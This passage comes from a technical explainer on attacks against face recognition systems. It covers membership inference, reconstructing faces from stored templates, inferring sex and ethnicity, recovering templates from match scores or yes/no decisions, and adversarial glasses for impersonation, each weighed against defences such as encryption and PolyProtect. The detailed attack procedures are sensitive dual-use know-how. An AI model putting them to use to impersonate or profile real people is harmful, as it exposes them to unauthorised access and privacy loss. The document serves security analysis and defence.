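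*A Comprehensive Analysis of Factors Impacting Membership Inference*, a follow-up by DeAlcala, Mancera and colleagues, examines what a developer can do to change the result, using another face recognition model, AdaFace. The detector was right 84% of the time on the ordinary model. Removing dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent memorisation, raised this to 87% and barely changed face recognition accuracy (from 96.3% to 96.2%).

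They also trained a model that processed some photos more often than others:

| What the detector could use | Photos shown once per pass | 10 times | 20 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of an early layer | 72% | 74% | 73% | 72% |
| The embedding | 75% | 76% | 80% | 85% |
| Activations of four layers | 76% | 81% | 85% | 87% |

The non-members in these tests came from other datasets, one of which contained computer-generated faces. The early layer's accuracy hardly changed with repetition, as it would if the detector was recognising which dataset a photo came from and not whether the model had trained on it. Dataset differences may also explain the 81% accuracy on the ordinary model from a single embedding, since Liew and Takahashi had almost no success with single embeddings when members and non-members came from the same dataset. The rise from 76% to 87% is better evidence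 of memorisation, because all the training photos came from the same source.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Attacks Against Face Recognition Model without Classification Layers*, found a trace of the training data in the batch-normalisation layers. During training, these layers keep running averages of the values that pass through them, and the averages remain in the finished model. The attacker runs a photo and its mirror image through the network, measures how far the resulting values are from the stored averages, and feeds the distances to a very simple classifier.

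In Huang and colleagues' harder test, the attacker had no training photos and practised on a substitute model. The attack was right 83% to 87% of the time. Members and non-members both came from the ArcFace training set, so a difference between datasets can't explain this accuracy. Without the mirror image, the attack was right only 62% to 71% of the time. Huang and colleagues found this improvement by experiment and don't explain it, so an independent check would be welcome. When the attacker had even a small part of the training photos, the attack was right about 92% of the time on another dataset, and 97% if the developer had also trained on mirrored photos.

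### Reconstructing training faces

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart introduced model inversion for faces in 2015. They chose a name from a classifier's labels and adjusted an image until the classifier matched it to that name with high confidence. This produced a recognisable, if blurry, face.

Huang and colleagues used their membership score instead of that confidence, which an extractor doesn't output. They generated random faces with StyleGAN, a network that produces realistic portraits, kept the highest-scoring 10% as likely training photos, and adjusted these faces to raise their scores further. To evaluate the results, they used the discarded classification layer to find the training identity nearest to each face, and also classified each face with a separately trained network. The second network's top prediction matched that identity 10% of the time, and its top five predictions included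 it 27.5% of the time.

Those numbers are weaker evidence of leakage than they look. The faces already scored 7.3% and 19.3% before Huang and colleagues adjusted them. An invented face may resemble one of so many identities by chance. The attacker also can't choose whose face to reconstruct and doesn't learn the person's name. The procedure finds the closest matches by searching the training photos, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

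The same method did better when the attacker had the classification layer, reaching 25% on the first guess and 48% within five. Once training is over, an operator can delete saved copies of the model that still contain this layer without losing anything.

### Inference through a fine-tuned model

A company that builds on a bought extractor may expose the people in the seller's training data. Liew and Takahashi trained a base model on 8,631 people and gave the attacker access only to systems built on top of it:

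| What the attacker sees | AUC from one photo or pair | AUC from 50 photos per person |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Similarity scores between two photos | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Probabilities from a classifier fine-tuned on 20 other people | 0.51 | 0.62 |

So a classifier for 20 people still contained a little information about the thousands of people whose faces trained the base model. Computing the similarity scores took 1,225 comparisons for each person tested, one for every pair of photos.

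These AUCs are much lower than the 0.98 that Öztürk and Marcel found with 10,000 people. One probable reason is that Liew and Takahashi trained their base model without an angular margin, so training did less to pull the embeddings of each person's photos together. Öztürk and Marcel saw little difference between the three losses they tested, but all three had a margin.

Rounding every output to one significant figure made no difference to the attacks. Random noise stopped the attack on embeddings only when it was about five times as large as the embedding values, which would also make the embeddings useless for recognition. When the fine-tuned classifier returned only its top name and probability, the attack's AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

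### What a positive result is worth

Elena needs more than an AUC to judge how far to believe a positive result. She also needs to know how many people the attacker wrongly flags and how likely she was to be in the training set to begin with. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) stresses that members are usually a tiny share of everyone an attacker might test.

Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data. If the attack flags 5% of those 100 and 1% of the other 9,900, it flags 5 people who were in the training data and 99 who weren't. A flagged person therefore has only a 4.8% chance (5 in 104) of having been in the training data.

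This is roughly what an AUC of 0.68 means in practice, if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width. The table repeats the calculation for better attacks, always with a cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of non-members:

| AUC | Members flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a member, if 1% of those tested are | The same, if half are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 5% | 4.8% | 83% |
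| 0.80 | 13% | 11% | 93% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 46% | 99% |

When members are rare, a person flagged by a test with an almost perfect AUC still has less than an even chance of being a member. A film star who suspects that a web collection contains her photos is much more likely to be in it to begin with, so even a weak test can be informative for her.

*On the Discredibility* adds that the attacks tend to find groups of similar pictures rather than single ones, because non-members that resemble a member get similar scores. In face recognition this partly helps the attacker, since the group may be all the photos of one person. But it also suggests that someone who looks very like a member could be wrongly identified as one.

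### What in-house hosting takes away

Every attack described so far needs embeddings, scores, probabilities or weights. The argument for in-house hosting is strongest here, because an outsider at the door gets none of these if Anna's employer trained its own extractor.

In principle, yes/no answers still carry some information, because photos of a person in the training set should match each other a little more often than photos of someone outside it. To exploit that, Ben would have to choose both photos in each comparison, but the door compares him only with the people in its gallery, and he can't enrol Elena to test her. Even an insider who could enrol her would need hundreds of comparisons to get a weak result. Without detailed outputs, tampered training code doesn't reveal who was in the training set either.

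However, the traces remain in the weights. An administrator who can log the embeddings can run any of the person-level tests. A thief who copies the model file can run all the tests, and so can anyone else if the extractor is publicly downloadable.

### Defences that reduce the traces

Training on more people is the only design choice Öztürk and Marcel tested that substantially weakened the signal while also improving recognition. The drawback is that the company has to collect many more people's faces to protect each person.

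Shorter training also helps. With 100,000 people, the AUC of the mean pairwise cosine rose by 0.16 between 5 and 40 passes through the data, so it must have been close to chance after five. With 10,000 people it rose by 0.38. With 1,000 it was already near 1 after ten passes, so stopping early is little use to a company with a small training set. Stopping early may also make the model less accurate.

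Some developers train on computer-generated faces instead. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) trained 11 extractors on 11 synthetic datasets and identified the right dataset every time from embeddings alone. They then tried to identify which collection of real photos each face generator had used, and succeeded for 6 of the 11. This second result is weak because seven of the generators had used FFHQ, a public collection of real faces, so an attacker who guessed FFHQ every time would have done better. Neither result identifies a person, and synthetic data may still be a good defence for individuals.

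Differential privacy limits what any attack can find out, including attacks not yet invented. In the usual method, the developer caps how much each photo can change the weights at each step and adds random noise. A number called ε measures the protection, and a smaller ε is stricter. If an attack wrongly flags 1% of non-members, it can correctly flag at most about *e*<sup>ε</sup> times that percentage of members, apart from a small allowance. That limit is 2.7% for ε = 1, but for ε = 5 the formula gives 148%, which sets no limit because it is above 100%.

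Differential privacy's guarantee normally applies to one photo. If Elena has 68 photos in the training set, the average per person for ArcFace, the worst-case ε for her as a person is 68 times as high. The developer would have to cap the combined influence of all her photos, which takes more noise or more people. Öztürk and Marcel left differential privacy for future work, so their study doesn't show how much it would reduce accuracy.

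### The same tests as an audit

Elena may want to run the test herself. If a company used her photos unlawfully, membership inference is one of the few ways to find out without the company's help. Öztürk and Marcel mention the right to erasure under European data protection law as a reason to develop the technique. A closed server blocks her as effectively as it blocks an attacker, so the operator's privacy measure also hides the operator's own conduct.

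DeAlcala and colleagues therefore designed MINT for an auditor with official access. They cite the European Parliament's 2023 position on AI rules, under which national authorities could request trained models. An auditor inside the company can read activations that no outsider sees, but the developer can still influence the result. In the AdaFace experiment, photos that the model processed less often were harder to detect, and the follow-up paper warns that developers could use this to hide data they had no right to use.

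Regulators could ask developers to make their models easier to audit. In *Active Membership Inference Test (aMINT)*, DeAlcala, Morales and colleagues (2025) train the detector together with the model it will later check, and report over 80% accuracy. An attacker who obtained such a detector could use it to test whether someone's face was in the training data, so it needs the same protection as the model's weights.

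An auditor also needs a fair comparison group of people whose photos came from the same source as the training photos but were left out of training. Usually only the developer can provide one. A regulator could require developers to set some people aside and register who they are before training starts, since a developer who picked the group afterwards could choose faces that make the test fail.

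## What do stored face templates reveal about the people enrolled?

Elena's photos may have trained the extractor, but the employer's gallery stores Anna's template, the 512 numbers that represent her face. Nobody can read these numbers by eye, but a thief who copies the gallery can use the right software to guess facts about Anna that the employer never recorded, and to generate a portrait that the system accepts as her.

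### Two meanings of attribute inference

Researchers use "attribute inference" for two attacks. In one, the attacker knows most of a training record and tries to infer the missing field. Suppose a clinic trains a model to predict a drug dose from a patient's age, weight and genetic variant. An attacker who knows a patient's age, weight and dose can try each variant in the model and keep the one that makes it predict the known dose. This attack hardly applies to an extractor, whose training records contain only a photo and an identity label. The nearest equivalent is reconstructing a training face, which works poorly without the classification layer.

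In the other attack, the attacker trains a classifier to predict a trait such as sex, age or ethnicity directly from Anna's template, an embedding that the extractor produced only to identify her.

### Sex and ethnicity in an embedding

Training an extractor favours any feature that stays the same across photos of one person and differs between people. Facial features that go with sex and ethnicity meet both conditions, so the embedding can reflect them even though developers don't train extractors to recognise a person's sex. By the same reasoning, but without measurements to confirm it, a lasting medical condition that changes the face could leave a trace in the embedding, while a cold probably wouldn't.

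In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) measured how much the embeddings from an ArcFace extractor reveal about sex and ethnicity. They computed embeddings of labelled photos, trained several kinds of classifier on them and tested the classifiers on other people. The best one reached a balanced accuracy of 96.0% for sex and 90.0% for ethnicity, in four groups, compared with 50% and 25% for guessing. Balanced accuracy averages the results for each group, so every group counts equally regardless of its size.

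How accurately a person's sex can be inferred from an embedding depends on the classifier. A linear classifier, which only adds up weighted numbers from the embedding, was correct 65.1% of the time. A neural network with four hidden layers reached 95.8% on the same embeddings. An operator who tested its templates with only the linear classifier would underestimate how much they reveal.

To attack Anna's template this way, Ben needs labelled examples from the same extractor. He can run public photos through it if he has access, or label part of the stolen gallery himself. First names would often be enough to label people's sex. Anna's employer already knows her sex but may never have recorded her ethnic origin, which European data protection law treats as a special category of personal data.

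### What it costs to remove an attribute

A template that identifies Anna also determines her sex, because her sex is a fact about her. Öztürk and colleagues use this to show that no method can remove an attribute completely and leave identification intact. Removing the attribute also doesn't help if the attacker already has a labelled template of Anna, since the attacker can match it to the stored one.

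Their own method, TEMPER, compresses each embedding into a shorter list of numbers. During training, a second network is trained to predict the attribute from the shorter list, and TEMPER adjusts the compression to make those predictions as uncertain as possible. Training also keeps the templates from two photos of the same person about as similar as they were before compression. Without this constraint, the method could succeed by giving everyone the same template, which would hide their sex but make the system useless.

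The table gives the share of genuine comparisons that the system still accepts at a FAR of 1 in 1,000. Without any removal, it accepts 97.6%.

| Method | Sex identified at most 52.5% of the time | Sex at most 60% | Ethnicity at most 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPER | 82.4% | 94.2% | 95.0% |
| FaRM, a network that scrambles the attribute | 76.7% | 80.0% | 79.9% |
| PE-MIU, which shuffles blocks of the template | 64.7% | 87.9% | 94.6% |
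| Keeping only the main components, without attribute labels | 5.1% | 82.3% | 82.2% |

Hiding sex almost completely therefore raises the FRR from 2.4% to 17.6%, so a door would wrongly reject enrolled people about one time in six. Hiding it partially raises the FRR much less. Even crude compression does fairly well at 60%, and Öztürk and colleagues were right to include it as a baseline, because several published methods did worse.

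Claims that a method completely removes an attribute need care, because a different attacker may still recover it. In one variant of TEMPER, the network used in training could identify sex at most 51.8% of the time, but a newly trained attacker did so at least 62.2% of the time. With a method called LEACE, the linear classifier did no better than chance, but the neural network was still 96.0% accurate. The table's ethnicity figures are also optimistic, because accuracy against the TEMPER setting in the last column rose from 36.2% to 53.4% when Öztürk and colleagues trained attackers on data more like the test photos.

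### From a template back to a face

Template inversion once produced small, blurry pictures. Attackers can now use image generators that already produce realistic faces, so they only have to find the input that produces a face matching the template.

Arc2Face is such a generator. Its developers trained it on 42 million face photos to produce portraits from an embedding, with the same identity each time. It accepts embeddings from only one extractor, though, and a different extractor would place Anna's face in an unrelated direction. Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2024), in *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model*, solved this with an adapter, a single linear layer that translates between the two. Leaving out a possible constant term, the adapter is a table of weights **W**, and training looks for

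$$\min_{\mathbf{W}}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \mathbf{W}\mathbf{e}_i-\mathbf{g}_i\rVert^2$$

Here **e**<sub>i</sub> is the embedding of photo *i* from the extractor under attack, and **g**<sub>i</sub> is the same photo's embedding from the generator's extractor. The attacker runs 60,000 public photos through both extractors and adjusts **W** until the translated embeddings are as close as possible to the generator's. The attacker then multiplies Anna's stolen template by **W** and passes the result to Arc2Face, which generates a portrait.

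The attacker needs only the target extractor's embeddings for the 60,000 photos, not its weights. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues did the work on one consumer graphics card. Their reconstructions matched more often than those of earlier methods, and more accurate extractors were more vulnerable. This makes sense, because an embedding that identifies a person more reliably must contain more information about their face.

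### What counts as success

A portrait can look convincing and still show the wrong person, so researchers check whether a face recognition system matches it to the right one. *LBFTI* (2026) distinguishes between the system that produced the stolen template and a system the attacker never used to prepare the attack. A check against the first shows whether Ben could get through Anna's door, and a check against the second shows whether he could also open an account elsewhere that relies on her face.

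The reported success rate for reconstructing faces from templates can depend heavily on the similarity threshold. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) counts a reconstruction as successful if a separate ArcFace network gives it a similarity of at least 0.105 to the real face. That corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees, while unrelated faces are around 90 degrees apart. A door system with a threshold of 0.5 would reject many of the reconstructions that pass this test.

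Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, tested reconstructions on four other systems. They used a similar approach to the Arc2Face attack, with a small nonlinear network in place of the linear adapter and a different generator. The test covered 1,000 faces from a celebrity dataset, at a FAR of 1%:

| Extractor that produced the template | MobileFace | ElasticFace | GhostFaceNet | ArcFace | Average |
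|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 99.2% | 93.8% | 65.7% | 76.1% | 83.7% |
| IR152 | 95.0% | 85.2% | 58.4% | 70.3% | 77.2% |
| DCTDP, "privacy-preserving" | 98.5% | 91.8% | 68.4% | 78.8% | 84.4% |
| MinusFace, "privacy-preserving" | 96.5% | 71.3% | 44.5% | 58.1% | 67.6% |

FaceTI, an earlier method by Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, had average success rates of 72.7% and 66.0% on the first two extractors. Han and colleagues' success rates fell to 7.5% and 6.2% when they passed the embeddings to the generator without translation.

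The two privacy-preserving systems disguise the picture before recognition but leave the embedding unprotected, so they offer little protection against template theft. A false acceptance rate of 1% is lenient, and a system with a lower rate would reject more of the portraits.

Inversion is close to perfect in the original system. In *GMoE-FTI*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared four earlier methods on ArcFace templates from Labeled Faces in the Wild. At a FAR of 0.1%, between 98.8% and 100% of reconstructions matched the photo behind the template, and between 63% and 98% matched other photos of the same person. The first range applies to Anna's door, because the door compares Ben's portrait with the template he stole.

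These experiments feed the portrait into the software directly. At a real door, Ben would have to show it to the camera and get past the antispoofer, or break into the connection between the camera and the software.

### When the thief has no access to the extractor

An inverter is normally useless on templates from an extractor it wasn't trained for. Shen and colleagues tested the four earlier methods on templates from six unfamiliar extractors, and at most 0.2% of the reconstructions matched, close to the 0.1% expected by chance. One of the four was the method that Dai, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe in *CLIP-FTI* as transferring better between models. They mean that its reconstructions fool other recognition systems, not that it can invert other systems' templates.

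This is an advantage for an operator who trains its own extractor and keeps it secret, because someone who steals only the gallery cannot produce pairs of embeddings for the adapter.

Shen and colleagues claim to have overcome this obstacle. They trained five inverters on five different kinds of extractor and added a network that weights each one. On the six extractors not used in training, 25% to 37% of the reconstructions matched the original photo at a FAR of 0.1%, and about 15% to 17% matched another photo of the person. The result is hard to explain, because each inverter on its own did little or no better than chance on those extractors. It is too early to conclude that a secret extractor no longer protects a stolen gallery until somebody reproduces the result with an extractor built entirely from scratch.

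If the gallery contains names, a thief may have an easier route, which is to look up employees' photos online and pair them with the stolen templates. The adapter has 512 × 512 weights and each pair supplies 512 equations, so about 512 pairs would be enough in principle. In practice the thief would need more, because the online photos differ from the enrolment photos. The published attack used 60,000 exact pairs. Still, keeping the extractor secret may not protect a company with several thousand employees and a staff page. If the extractor runs on the server that stores the gallery, the thief can probably copy both.

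### Rebuilding a template from similarity scores

An attacker may not need to steal the gallery if the matcher's scores reveal enough about the faces in it. Early attacks assembled a face from parts, like a police sketch. In *Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems Against Composite Face Reconstruction Attack*, Mansourifar and Shi (2020) combined eyes, noses, lips and other parts from a free drawing program and kept whatever raised an online service's confidence score. They needed the score to guide the search because the parts allow about 31 billion faces. They found that rounding the scores, a standard defence, didn't stop the attack. The evidence is thin, though, because they evaluated only three faces, comparing 17 traits such as baldness and a double chin. One reconstruction had a beard that the real person lacked.

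Later work reconstructs faces from similarity scores using mathematical search instead of drawn parts. Examples include *Darker than Black-Box* (Razzhigaev, Kireev and colleagues, 2021) and *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025).

An attacker who can send embeddings directly to the matcher needs far fewer attempts than one who can only show pictures to the camera. In the three-number example, Anna's template is (0.6, 0.8, 0). If Ben submits (1, 0, 0), the matcher returns 0.6. For (0, 1, 0) it returns 0.8, and for (0, 0, 1) it returns 0. Ben now has the whole template from three scores, and he could recover a 512-number template from 512 scores in the same way.

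In *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) reduced the number of scores needed to about 50 by testing the directions in which faces vary most, since real templates don't fill all 512 dimensions evenly. How far this works depends on the extractor. With the ArcFace network of Öztürk and colleagues, the system still accepted 92.0% of genuine comparisons when a template was cut to its 42 main components, but some information was evidently missing.

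An attack that simply submitted the templates of random real faces needed about 60 scores. This is a risk for any operator whose terminal displays scores, because somebody with the same extractor might learn a good deal about Anna's template by holding up 60 photos of strangers. However, the camera would add errors, and the antispoofer should reject the photos.

### Rebuilding a template from yes and no

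Rahimi and colleagues also reconstructed templates from accept and reject decisions alone. Suppose again that all embeddings lie in one plane and the threshold is 0.5. The matcher then accepts any embedding within 60 degrees of Anna's template on either side. Her template lies exactly halfway between the two edges of that range, so Ben can locate it by finding both edges.

He starts with any embedding that the matcher accepts by mistake, which takes 1,000 attempts on average at a FAR of 1 in 1,000. Next he picks one outside the range and tests the midpoint between the two. If the matcher accepts the midpoint, the edge lies further out, and if not, it lies further in. Each test halves the uncertainty, and after 20 he knows the edge very precisely. In 512 dimensions he needs 512 such points, and each gives one equation, **q** · **f** = 0.5, where **q** is the point and **f** is Anna's template.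 The total is about

$$1{,}000 + 20\times 512 = 11{,}240 \text{ attempts}$$

The attack recovered 97.6% to 100% of templates almost exactly in tests with two extractors and two datasets. A faster version uses a face generator to rule out solutions that don't correspond to a real face, and needs about 2,000 attempts. But it has to calculate how small changes to a picture affect the embedding, which normally requires the extractor's weights. Keeping the weights secret would therefore make the attack take about five times as long.

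The attacker has to control the camera or the connection between extractor and matcher, which is plausible for an insider or someone who has already broken into the network. A visitor at the door can't carry out the attack, because they can only present a face. Locking a template after a few rejected attempts would usually end the attack in its first phase, when nearly every attempt fails.

### Protected templates

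Operators store passwords as hashes so that a thief can't read them. Ordinary hashing doesn't work for faces, because no two photos of the same person are identical and their hashes won't match. Ordinary encryption can protect templates in storage, but the system has to decrypt them for every comparison.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24745 sets three requirements for protecting templates. Irreversibility means that nobody can feasibly recover the original template from the protected one. Unlinkability means that nobody can match the same person's protected templates across two systems. Renewability means that the operator can issue a new protected template from the same face after a leak, much as it would reset a password.

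One design keeps the template on a card that the employee carries. *ISO/IEC-Compliant Match-on-Card Face Verification with Short Binary Templates* (2025) reduces the template to 64 or 128 bits, each recording only the sign of a number. The card returns a decision but no score. The equal error rates were 10.3% and 8.4%, and the system wrongly refused 16.4% of genuine attempts at a FAR of 1%. These figures are rough because the test used only 412 photos of 55 people, but they are much too high for a busy door.

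PolyProtect, developed at Idiap, keeps more detail. It takes five numbers from the embedding, raises each to a different power, multiplies each by a secret coefficient and adds the results:

$$p = c_1v_1^{e_1}+c_2v_2^{e_2}+c_3v_3^{e_3}+c_4v_4^{e_4}+c_5v_5^{e_5}$$

The exponents are the numbers 1 to 5 in random order, and the coefficients are nonzero whole numbers between −50 and 50. The system applies the formula repeatedly along the embedding. Many different sets of five numbers give the same *p*, so inversion should be difficult.

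Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026) explain in *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings* that an attacker who knows the exponents and coefficients can sometimes recover a close approximation of the embedding from a PolyProtected template with ordinary optimisation software. One reason may be that the numbers in the embedding are small. In an embedding of length 1, a typical number is about 0.04. With a coefficient of 40, it contributes 1.6 to the sum if its exponent is 1, but only 0.064 if its exponent is 2. An unlucky choice of coefficients therefore gives a sum that almost reveals one of the five numbers.

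Their remedy is to attack every new key before using it. The system draws random coefficients and exponents, tries to invert the result, and draws again until the attempt fails even by a very lenient standard for success. This excludes keys that are weak against the software they tried, but a different method might still succeed. Han and colleagues report that their reconstruction method, which they tried on PolyProtect and two other schemes, also works on protected embeddings. *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025) found that PolyProtect templates still revealed a substantial amount about sex, age and ethnicity. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) likewise trained a small classifier to predict such traits from protected templates without reconstructing a face.

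Unlinkability can also conflict with a system's purpose. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues want to use PolyProtect when distributing humanitarian aid, where someone might enrol twice to get a double share. The system can detect this if everyone shares one key, but not if each enrolment has its own, because the two templates then don't match. They found three ways of choosing a shared key that resisted their inversion attack, but a thief who obtains that key has it for the whole gallery.

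### Comparing encrypted templates

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The matcher can multiply Anna's encrypted template by an encrypted new embedding to get an encrypted similarity, which only the holder of the secret key can read. Accuracy hardly drops, because the calculation is the same as for unencrypted templates. In the comparison in *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks*, only encrypted templates leaked no personal traits.

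Encrypting templates makes matching slower. In *CipherFace* (2025), encryption, comparison and decryption together took about 38 milliseconds, too short a delay to notice at a door. But the comparison alone took 29 milliseconds, so checking a face against 10,000 people one by one would take almost five minutes. *IDFace* (2025) avoids most of this work by reorganising the templates. It searches a million encrypted templates in 126 milliseconds, about twice as long as an unencrypted search, whereas many earlier encrypted systems were hundreds of times slower than unprotected ones.

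The attacks by Rahimi and colleagues work against any protection that preserves recognition accuracy, including encryption, because an encrypted matcher still has to give correct answers. Older encrypted systems returned a similarity score, so about 50 queries would be enough, while newer ones return only the match decision. Encryption also fails if the thief obtains the secret key. Rahimi and colleagues cite an attack by Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel that uses the key to reconstruct faces from encrypted templates.

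### What in-house hosting does for the gallery

If Anna's employer keeps the gallery on its own server, a cloud provider's staff can't copy it, and a break-in at the provider doesn't expose it. Homomorphic encryption could provide much of this benefit in the cloud too, as long as the company kept the key.

In-house hosting doesn't change what the gallery contains. *LBFTI* lists database leaks, internal breaches and intercepted transmissions as ways to obtain templates. An administrator who copies unprotected templates and can run the extractor can infer people's sex and ethnicity and generate portraits that match in nearly every case. If the company also keeps the enrolment photos, the administrator doesn't need to invert the templates.

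Replacing templates after a leak may not protect people the way replacing passwords does. If the company trained a new extractor and re-enrolled everyone, the old templates would stop working at its own door. But the cross-system results of Han and colleagues suggest that a portrait generated from Anna's old template would still match her in other systems, including the company's new one. The company therefore has to protect the templates before they leak. The practical minimum is to encrypt them, keep the key on a separate machine and delete the enrolment photos once they are no longer needed.

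## How does a small change to a face make the model see someone else?

Ben can't open Anna's door with his own face, because the extractor places it 61 degrees from her template and the threshold of 0.5 admits only faces within 60 degrees. He could steal her template, corrupt the training data, or alter his face until the extractor places it slightly closer to her template. He doesn't have to look like Anna to do this, and a guard may still recognize him as Ben wearing an odd pair of glasses.

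### Two goals and one limit

Let **x** be the picture of Ben's face, **δ** the change he makes to it, *f* the extractor and **a** Anna's template. To impersonate her, Ben looks for

$$\max_{\boldsymbol\delta}\ \cos\big(f(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol\delta),\,\mathbf{a}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } i$$

If he is on a watchlist and wants to avoid recognition, he uses his own template **b** and looks for the smallest similarity:

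$$\min_{\boldsymbol\delta}\ \cos\big(f(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol\delta),\,\mathbf{b}\big)\quad\text{subject to the same limit}$$

The index *i* runs over all the brightness values in the picture. A colour picture of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 of them, each between 0 and 255. The limit ε is the most that any one value can change, often about 8 in digital experiments.

Ben can stop well before he reaches the closest possible match. *A Multi-task Adversarial Attack Against Face Authentication* (2024) counts an attack as successful once the altered face is close enough to the enrolled one to meet the system's threshold. Ben also doesn't need Anna's stored template, because running another photo of her through the same extractor gives him something close to it.

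Evasion, which many papers call dodging, is usually easier than impersonation because Ben can leave the region around his own template in almost any direction, while impersonating Anna requires him to enter the region around hers. Raising the threshold makes Anna harder to impersonate but also makes it easier for someone on a watchlist to avoid a match.

### One step, with numbers

Suppose a picture has only three pixels, and the extractor divides each pixel's brightness by the length of the vector the three form. Ben's picture is (160, 0, 120), with a length of 200, so his embedding is (0.80, 0, 0.60), as in the earlier example. Anna's template is (0.60, 0.80, 0), and its similarity to Ben's embedding is 0.48.

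The attacker first calculates the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on the similarity. Making the first pixel brighter by one unit raises the similarity by about 0.0011, and doing the same to the second raises it by 0.0040. For the third pixel it lowers the similarity by 0.0014. Ben should therefore brighten the first two pixels and darken the third. A signed gradient step changes each by the same amount α in the helpful direction:

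$$\boldsymbol\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\boldsymbol\delta+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{\boldsymbol\delta}\cos),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)$$

The clip is the projection. It moves any change that has gone past the limit back to the limit. With a step of 3 and a limit of 5, Ben gets in on the second step:

| Stage | Picture | Similarity to Anna | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | (160, 0, 120) | 0.480 | refusal |
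| After the first step | (163, 3, 117) | 0.499 | refusal |
| Second step, before projection | (166, 6, 114) | 0.518 | changes of 6 break the limit |
| Second step, after projection | (165, 5, 115) | 0.512 | match |

To evade recognition, he would use his own template and reverse the signs.

Ben started unusually close to the threshold. Most strangers start near 90 degrees, but a real picture has far more than three values to change. If changing one value by one unit moved the similarity by an average of two millionths (a made-up figure), changing all 37,632 values by 8 in the right directions would move it by about 0.60. Changing them in random directions would move it by only about 0.003, because the effects would mostly cancel.

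Measurements on the ArcFace extractor show the same gap between random and directed changes. *Envisage* (2026), a paper on previewing the results of nose surgery, reports 255 tests with random noise on part of the face. At the median rate it measured, noise with a total length of 10,000 would shift the similarity by about 0.06. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested directed changes of at most 8 per value, or a total length of at most about 14,200. The strongest attack lowered the similarity between a photo and its altered copy from 1 to −0.58 on average. The comparison is rough because the pictures and the altered areas differed, but a test with random noise is still very weak evidence of safety from an attacker.

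Ben needs the extractor's weights to calculate the gradient. Developers do the same calculation during training to adjust the weights, but Ben keeps the weights fixed and uses it to change the picture.

### The face detector gets in the way

Even with the extractor's weights, Ben can fail if he ignores the parts of the system that process the photo before the extractor does. Croft and colleagues altered 3,000 photos of 300 celebrities to evade recognition, using the exact weights of the extractor under attack. When they prepared the alterations with the same face detector as the target system, the attacks worked in 99% to 100% of cases. With a different detector, which crops the face differently, one attack's success rate fell to 22%. Their threshold allowed a FAR of 5%, which is lenient and makes evasion harder than it would be at a door with a stricter threshold.

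The change can also affect the detector. When Croft and colleagues reran the detector on altered photos, the box around the face moved slightly, and in their strongest attack the average similarity rose from −0.58 to −0.30.

Keeping the choice of detector secret gives an operator only limited protection. When Croft and colleagues prepared changes for several detectors and resizing methods at once, the attack's success rate for one mismatched pair of detectors rose from 66% to 90%.

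### Glasses that someone can print and wear

Somebody standing at a door can't use a change of 8 units in each value, because he can't repaint his skin that precisely. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues reported that their invisible changes to whole faces averaged 1.7 units per pixel, while printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9.

They dropped the limit on the size of each change and restricted its area instead. The attacker could give the frames of a pair of glasses any colours, but the frames covered only about 6.5% of the picture. To find the colours, they minimised

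$$\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X}\text{loss}(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{r},\,\text{target})+\kappa_1\,TV(\mathbf{r})+\kappa_2\,NPS(\mathbf{r})$$

**r** is the pattern on the frames, and *X* is a set of photos of the wearer in slightly different poses. Summing over them favours a pattern that works at more than one angle. Sharif and colleagues also shifted and rotated the frames a little at every step, since real glasses slip. *TV*, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A low value means smooth patches of colour, which cameras capture more faithfully than fine speckles. *NPS*, the non-printability score, is high for colours that the printer can't produce. The constants κ<sub>1</sub> and κ<sub>2</sub> set the weight of these two terms relative to the first. To attack an extractor, the attacker would replace the loss with the cosine similarity to Anna's template.

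Three of the researchers wore the printed frames, which cost about 22 cents a pair. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows, with neutral expressions and small changes of pose. Evasion worked in 80% to 100% of photos, though one wearer needed larger frames against one of the networks. Impersonation was much less even:

| Wearer | Target | People the network knew | Success rate | With a threshold |
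|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | Milla Jovovich | 10 | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| Woman | Second man | 10 | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| Second man | Clive Owen | 10 | 16.1% | 0% |
| First man | John Malkovich | 143 | 100% | 100% |
| Woman | Colin Powell | 143 | 16.2% | 0% |
| Second man | Carson Daly | 143 | 100% | 100% |

For a door controlled by face recognition, the last column is the relevant one. In the column before it, an attempt succeeded if the target was the most probable name on the list, however low the probability. The last column also requires the probability to meet a threshold, set so that the network still accepted about 92% of genuine photos. With that threshold, two of the six attempts failed completely and two worked every time.

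The method carries over to the extractor at Anna's door, but the percentages don't, because these networks were also classifiers with both the wearer and the target on their lists of names.

### Paint, ink and light

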